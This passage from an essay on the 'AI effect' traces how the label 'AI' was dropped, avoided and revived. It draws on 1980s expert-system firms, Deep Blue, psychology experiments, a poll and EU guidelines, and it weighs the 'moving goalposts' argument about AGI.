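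Phillips also found the idea used as investment advice. William Janeway, an investment banker, told a 1983 meeting at MIT that only some pieces of AI's future deserved financing, and that those "may be the ones that by definition no longer are Artificial Intelligence". He wanted to know when research was ready to sell, and he treated losing the name as a good sign, not as a reason to complain or mock.

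Schank described how AI could miss out on credit even without being renamed, because people couldn't be impressed by a solution to a problem they thought was already solved. He told the 1984 panel that when he entered the field, about twenty years earlier, he would explain his work and people would reply, "You mean computers can't do that already?"

### Companies that avoided the name

On the same panel, Drew McDermott, also of Yale, described a worst case for the field in which military projects and startups fail, funding dries up, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He called this an "AI Winter" and thought it unlikely.

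Much of it happened to the companies Phillips studied. In 1986 forecasters expected the AI market to reach $2 billion to $12 billion by 1990, but she put actual revenues at around $400 million. She found that most financiers avoided "artificial intelligence" firms in the early 1990s. Companies that used the technology called their products "knowledge management systems" instead, or named the customer's problem, such as managing email. By 1999, she wrote, there was little mention of an AI industry. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *AI By Any Other Name* (2005) said that "the best way to kill a product" in that period was to put "AI" in its name.

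Some of the companies did well. i2 Technologies, founded in 1988 by a former employee of Texas Instruments' AI laboratory, had revenues of $362 million in 1998. Phillips considered it a modern expert-systems company, but it advertised itself as a leader in supply chain management. Patrick Winston, who supervised her thesis, had co-founded Ascent Technology, which sold airports and airlines software for jobs such as assigning planes to gates. Phillips suggested that his connection with MIT's AI laboratory may have hurt the company with venture capitalists, who were "still scared" of AI. Calling Ascent's whole first gate system "AI" would have been generous, because it had a small expert-system component and took a huge amount of ordinary work to connect it to other software.

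Phillips picked these firms because they had roots like those of the earlier ones, and she didn't count how many companies avoided the name. Her cases show that some successful firms did, but not how common it was. They also suggest two motives missing from McCarthy's line. One was AI's bad reputation, which came from disappointing products. The other was salesmanship. Phillips thought the 1980s firms had wasted far too much time debating rival reasoning methods in front of customers who only wanted their problems solved. A company that learned this lesson would have stopped talking about AI even if AI had been popular.

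### What was left for McCarthy to add

Turing had the general idea before McCarthy named the field. Nine of the fifteen sayings on O'Toole's list date from 1982 to 1985, when companies were rushing to sell expert systems and people had a practical reason to ask what counted as AI.

The two earliest sayings about machines in this compact form are Raphael's and Tesler's. Raphael worked at the Stanford Research Institute, a few miles from McCarthy's laboratory, and Tesler had worked in the laboratory. They might have got the idea from McCarthy, or he from them, or all three from the talk around Stanford. Nothing on O'Toole's list favors one of these explanations over the others.

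Most of the wording attributed to McCarthy had appeared earlier. Schank wrote "as soon as" in 1983, the anonymous saying of 1984 has "if it works", and Sheil, Schank and Hunter, and Ornstein all ended with some form of "not AI anymore". The new part is "no one calls it". Nearly all the earlier speakers said that the thing *isn't* AI once it works, which grants that people are right to stop calling it AI. In Meyer's version it may still be AI, and people have merely stopped saying so. Bostrom came close to this in 2006 when he spoke of labels. The change suits McCarthy, who went on calling working programs AI, and it is his contribution if the wording is his.

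## Whether the saying is true, and what it proves about goalposts

The saying describes what people do, so whether it is true doesn't depend on who said it first. The evidence includes a famous chess match, psychology experiments, a poll and a European law, and much of it fits the saying less well than people assume.

### Deep Blue and the value of chess

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by the end of the decade. People would then have to think more of computers, less of human thought, or less of chess, and he expected them to think less of chess.

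He was right about the date. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, newspapers around the world trumpeted the result, according to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a popular history of AI. Kasparov's first reaction was to suspect IBM of cheating, not to belittle the machine. In the first game it had sacrificed a piece for a short-term advantage, which looked to him like a desperate human move. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, said long afterwards that the program had failed to find a best move and had picked one at random.

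Kasparov had mistaken a glitch for a person, so anyone who thought less of that move after hearing Campbell's explanation was correcting an error. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to see a mind in a program that behaves a little like a person. If people often see too much in a machine at first, some of their later disappointment is justified.

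Douglas Hofstadter did almost exactly what Kurzweil had predicted. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which put Tesler's theorem into print, he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in an earlier match, in February 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought but now realized it didn't. His change of mind is an example of the intelligence claim, and his reasoning was sound. If a machine that can only play chess beats the world champion, then champion chess doesn't need general intelligence, and Hofstadter's guess was wrong.

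Kurzweil was only partly right about what would follow. Some people came to see chess as a weaker sign of intelligence, but they didn't lose interest in the game. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes chess as still thriving, with players using programs to train and to reexamine old theories. They also kept calling the programs AI. Distillations classes Deep Blue as "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning AI that does one specific task.

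Arithmetic is a better case for the intelligence claim, because the people who changed their minds measured intelligence professionally. The psychologist Louis Thurstone included numerical calculation in his 1938 tests of mental ability. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) recounts how it lost importance in intelligence tests after calculating machines spread. The paper argues that we now use "intelligence" to mean exceptional intelligence, so an ability stops counting once nearly everyone has it. This explanation has little to do with human pride, and it implies that anything else that made the ability common would have had the same effect as calculators.

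### What psychologists found when they tested it

It is easy to pick cases like these because they fit the saying. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford, ran experiments instead. They had noticed that discussions of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top players at the board game Go, drifted to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the experiments.

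The researchers listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them to some extent, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones. In the main test, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

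The researchers had also expected people who had just read about AI's advances to rate the shared attributes lower, but that didn't happen. These readers considered logic as essential to being human as readers of the tree article did. The project had five studies and 5,111 participants. One study checked whether people were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and another found that just mentioning AI's progress was enough to produce the effect.

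Santoro and Monin confusingly named their finding "the AI effect", a term other people use for something else. Their participants added new goalposts without removing the old ones. They were also asked to rate what makes someone human, not whether logic takes intelligence or whether a program that uses it is AI. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the two researchers noted that they had collected the data in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous, and they wondered whether people who use such tools every day would still feel threatened.

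*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later set of experiments with 920 people in China, did find the missing half. In the first experiment, 240 participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency (the capacity to think and act), read that robots were still at a primitive stage, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1, "more essential for robots", to 7, "more essential for humans". The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who read nothing and 5.20 among those who read about primitive robots. The first group's average was lower than the other two by about half a standard deviation (0.46 and 0.59), which is a moderate effect.

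A second experiment, with 350 people, found a similar drop, from 5.27 to 4.85, while ratings for feelings and personality barely moved. A sense that the line between humans and machines was blurring accounted for about a fifth of the drop. In a third experiment, some participants read that robots' behavior didn't prove humanlike agency, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different. They rated agency as slightly more essential to humans (4.84) than did people who read that robots really had it (4.63). So people who deny that machines really think may have less need to protect human distinctiveness by deciding that thinking matters less.

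The scale is the weak point. Someone who learns that robots plan well may reasonably decide that planning matters a lot *for robots*, which moves their answer toward 1 even if they value human planning as much as before. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans, which is a cleaner question. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that the results conflict because earlier studies used abilities people had long associated with machines, such as computation and detecting sounds. That explains some of the conflict but not all of it, because communicating was on both the Stanford list and theirs.

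Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that people rated both agency and the ability to feel as less uniquely human after seeing answers written by language models. This is close to the opposite of moving the goalposts, because people became less inclined to treat these traits as setting humans apart from machines. Together, the experiments show that reading about AI can modestly shift what people say about human nature, in directions that depend on the question. None of them tested whether people stop calling a technology AI once it works.

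### A poll and a legal definition

People often cite a poll that Gallup ran with Telescope and published in January 2025. It found that in the previous week, 99% of American adults had used at least one of six kinds of product with AI features, including navigation apps, weather apps and streaming services, but 64% didn't realize they were using AI.

The poll shows that people don't know what technology their phones use. Someone who never knew that a map app used AI can't have *stopped* calling it AI. To test the saying, a pollster would have to explain how the app works and then ask people what they would call it, or ask the same question over many years. The poll does give some support to the credit claim, because people can't credit a field if they don't know that it helped. But relabelling need not be the reason they don't know, since someone who opens a map wants directions and has no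 particular reason to think about the techniques behind them.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 look like much better evidence. They explain which software counts as an AI system under the European Union's AI Act, which puts duties on the makers and users of such systems. The guidelines exclude systems based on "classical heuristics" and give the example of a chess program that uses minimax. Such a program looks ahead through the possible moves, assumes that each side will play its best, and scores the resulting positions by a formula. Deep Blue largely worked this way, so it probably wouldn't count as AI under the guidelines.

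The Commission declined to call a working chess program AI, but not because it worked. The Commission was concerned with how far a system can draw inferences and adjust its output, as opposed to following fixed rules. The same guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, even though those systems are old. Under this definition, a modern chess program that has learned from millions of games has a much better claim to be AI than Deep Blue does. It also plays much better chess, so according to the saying it should have lost the name first.

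### The name has spread

The strongest evidence against the saying is how people use the word "AI" now. Language models work well enough that a great many people use them every day, and people still call them AI. When computer systems proved famous mathematical results in 2026, news reports credited AI. The label may fade once the novelty does, but that would not be "as soon as it works", as McCarthy's line has it, because ChatGPT has already been in wide use for four years.

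In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column for *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh (2025) points out that this is unusual, because the computer industry normally invents new names to make old ideas sound exciting. In the 2020s it attached an old name to new technology. Researchers had been avoiding that name not long before. Haigh quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who wrote that many machine learning experts would be "surprised and possibly irritated" to hear their work called AI, because to them AI was a list of failed ideas. Haigh says this was no longer true by the time Wooldridge's book came out in 2021.

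Haigh thinks the name came back because of popular culture. "Machine learning" sounds technical, but everyone has seen artificial intelligence in films. *AI as IA* (2025) describes "AI" as a buzzword since about 2010, one that everyone now wants to be associated with. The paper finds that the term's meaning is broadening to cover methods including search, expert systems and optimization. Deep Blue used search, so the term is regaining some of the meaning it had supposedly lost.

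The linguist Emily Bender (2026) goes further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start. Her list of things that people called AI in 2025 includes protein-folding systems, chess programs, machine translation, automatic transcription and shopping recommendations. Several of these are old and work well, so if the saying were true, people should have stopped calling them AI long ago. She also writes that during AI winters, research on particular tasks continued, "often without the 'AI' moniker".

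That last point suggests a better rule than McCarthy's, which is that people use the name "AI" when it helps them and drop it when it hurts. Whether the technology works is only part of the reason. The companies that hid their AI in the early 1990s had working products, and so do the companies that now put "AI" on everything. Bender and Haigh both think the name now brings too much credit, which is the opposite of the credit claim. Bender thinks impressive chatbots make unrelated products sold under the same name seem more credible. Both are severe critics of the industry, but one can accept their account of the word without sharing their low opinion of language models.

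### The goalpost argument

People still use the saying, and Tesler's theorem even more, against those who doubt that today's systems are intelligent. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Critics used to say that a task such as champion chess needed intelligence, and they took it back when a machine succeeded.
2. Critics now deny that language models are intelligent, or that they are AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks).
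3. Therefore today's denial is the same old bias.

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) says that we change our definition of intelligence whenever AI passes a test, apparently to exclude the best systems. Its examples are flawless conversation and translation, which people once considered unquestioned signs of intelligence. But the paper also offers another reading, that the changes reflect a better understanding of intelligence.

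The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, partly because the critics are different people. If one philosopher proposed chess as a test in 1960 and another dismisses language models today, neither has moved the goalposts. The argument also assumes that every past withdrawal was a mistake, but some were right. Hofstadter was right to withdraw, and so was anyone who felt understood by ELIZA in 1966, then read its rules and felt foolish. Finally, a biased critic can still be correct. If wounded pride leads a critic to deny that a model is intelligent, that is a reason to ignore the critic's confidence, but it isn't evidence about whether the model is intelligent.

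Hardly anyone denies that a language model is AI. People disagree about whether it is intelligent or general, which is a different and much harder question. Quoting the saying doesn't settle that question, because the saying is about which systems people call AI.

The history does show that people are bad at choosing tests of machine intelligence. Intelligent people repeatedly named a task that they thought only a thinking machine could do, and a machine then did it in some way they hadn't imagined. A critic who says today that no machine will ever do some task without "real" understanding therefore deserves little trust. But if passing past tests proved less than people expected, passing today's tests may also prove less than enthusiasts expect.

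### Reasons for changing the test

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave the best general reason for thinking that a test AI had passed was a poor test of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Engineers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score on a known task is little evidence of intelligence. He designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to be hard to prepare for. OpenAI's o3 model did well on them in late 2024, and a harder version followed in 2025. Although this looks like moving the goalposts, Chollet had also said he would stop when nobody could make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, at which point AGI would be here.

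Mihai Nadin, in *Intelligence at any price?* (2023), proposed that any comparison between a machine and a living mind should include the energy and data the machine uses, so two equal performances may differ in intelligence. This would give a principled reason to rank Deep Blue, with its enormous searches, below Kasparov. An awkward consequence is that more efficient chips could make the same program more intelligent. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* raises another difficulty. Evolution arrived at the human brain by something like brute force, so a comparison that counts only what one person learns in a lifetime leaves out most of what went into producing human intelligence.

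The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a more practical reason in December 2025. If someone had shown him that year's best models in 2020, he wrote, he would have been certain that they could automate half of all knowledge work. They hadn't done so, and he concluded that there was more to intelligence, and to jobs, than he had realized. This reasoning is good if the models hadn't automated the work because they lacked the ability, but companies may also just be slow to adopt new tools. In November 2026 Patel changed his mind about the pace, largely because of AI's advances in mathematics, and said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. His earlier argument still holds, because he had said what he expected to see and changed his view when the evidence changed.

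On the other side, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI has already arrived. They think current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards, including Turing's, and that critics keep raising the bar. They point out that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human has either. This is their strongest point, and it answers many popular objections to language models.

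They are less convincing when they treat the bar as something everybody had agreed on. *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects conflicting definitions. Mark Gubrud's, from 1997, requires systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Another requires only that a system be at least as intelligent as an average human. A language model could meet the second definition and fail the first, so two people who had each kept to a different one for thirty years would disagree about the model without either having moved the goalposts. It is also unclear what passing Turing's test settles. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* argues that Turing chose ordinary people as judges so that a pass would mark a change in how the public sees machines. Experts could accept that public opinion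 had changed and still think it was wrong.

### Telling a revision from an evasion

The date of an objection helps show whether the goalposts have moved. Bender grants that in 1950 good conversation would have looked like excellent evidence of thought. She says that ELIZA showed otherwise by 1966, when a few simple rules were enough to draw people in. That objection to conversation as a test is more than half a century older than ChatGPT. Similarly, the complaint that Deep Blue could only play chess rests on an idea much older than its win over Kasparov. Distillations recounts that the psychologist Charles Spearman held in 1904 that intelligence should be judged across many abilities together. An objection that nobody raised until after the machine succeeded is more suspicious, though it may still be right, because people can learn from seeing a test passed.

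It also helps to apply the new standard to people, because a standard that most people would fail can't be a fair test of whether a machine has human-level intelligence. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* observes that humans are unreliable, have uneven abilities and sometimes succeed through rote memory, and that we forgive these flaws in each other but treat them in AI as proof of an empty mind. The paper warns that the list of abilities reserved for humans could become a "god of the gaps", shrinking with every advance.

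Some critics' objections don't depend on how well a machine performs, so they have no goalpost to move. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing a word of the language. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either, however good its answers are. He may have been wrong, but a machine's success at a new task doesn't show that he was.

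The most useful critics say what would change their minds. Haigh gave the ChatGPT of the time a well-known puzzle about a game show, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. ChatGPT answered correctly. He then wrote six versions, each with a word or two changed so that switching no longer helped. In one, the host offered the contestant the open door with the goat behind it. ChatGPT advised switching every time, which suggested that it was relying on copies of the original puzzle in its training text. If a later model solves the altered versions, that objection no longer holds, and a critic who then drops the puzzle without comment is evading. It would be worth testing people on the six versions too, because many who half remember the puzzle would probably also advise switching.
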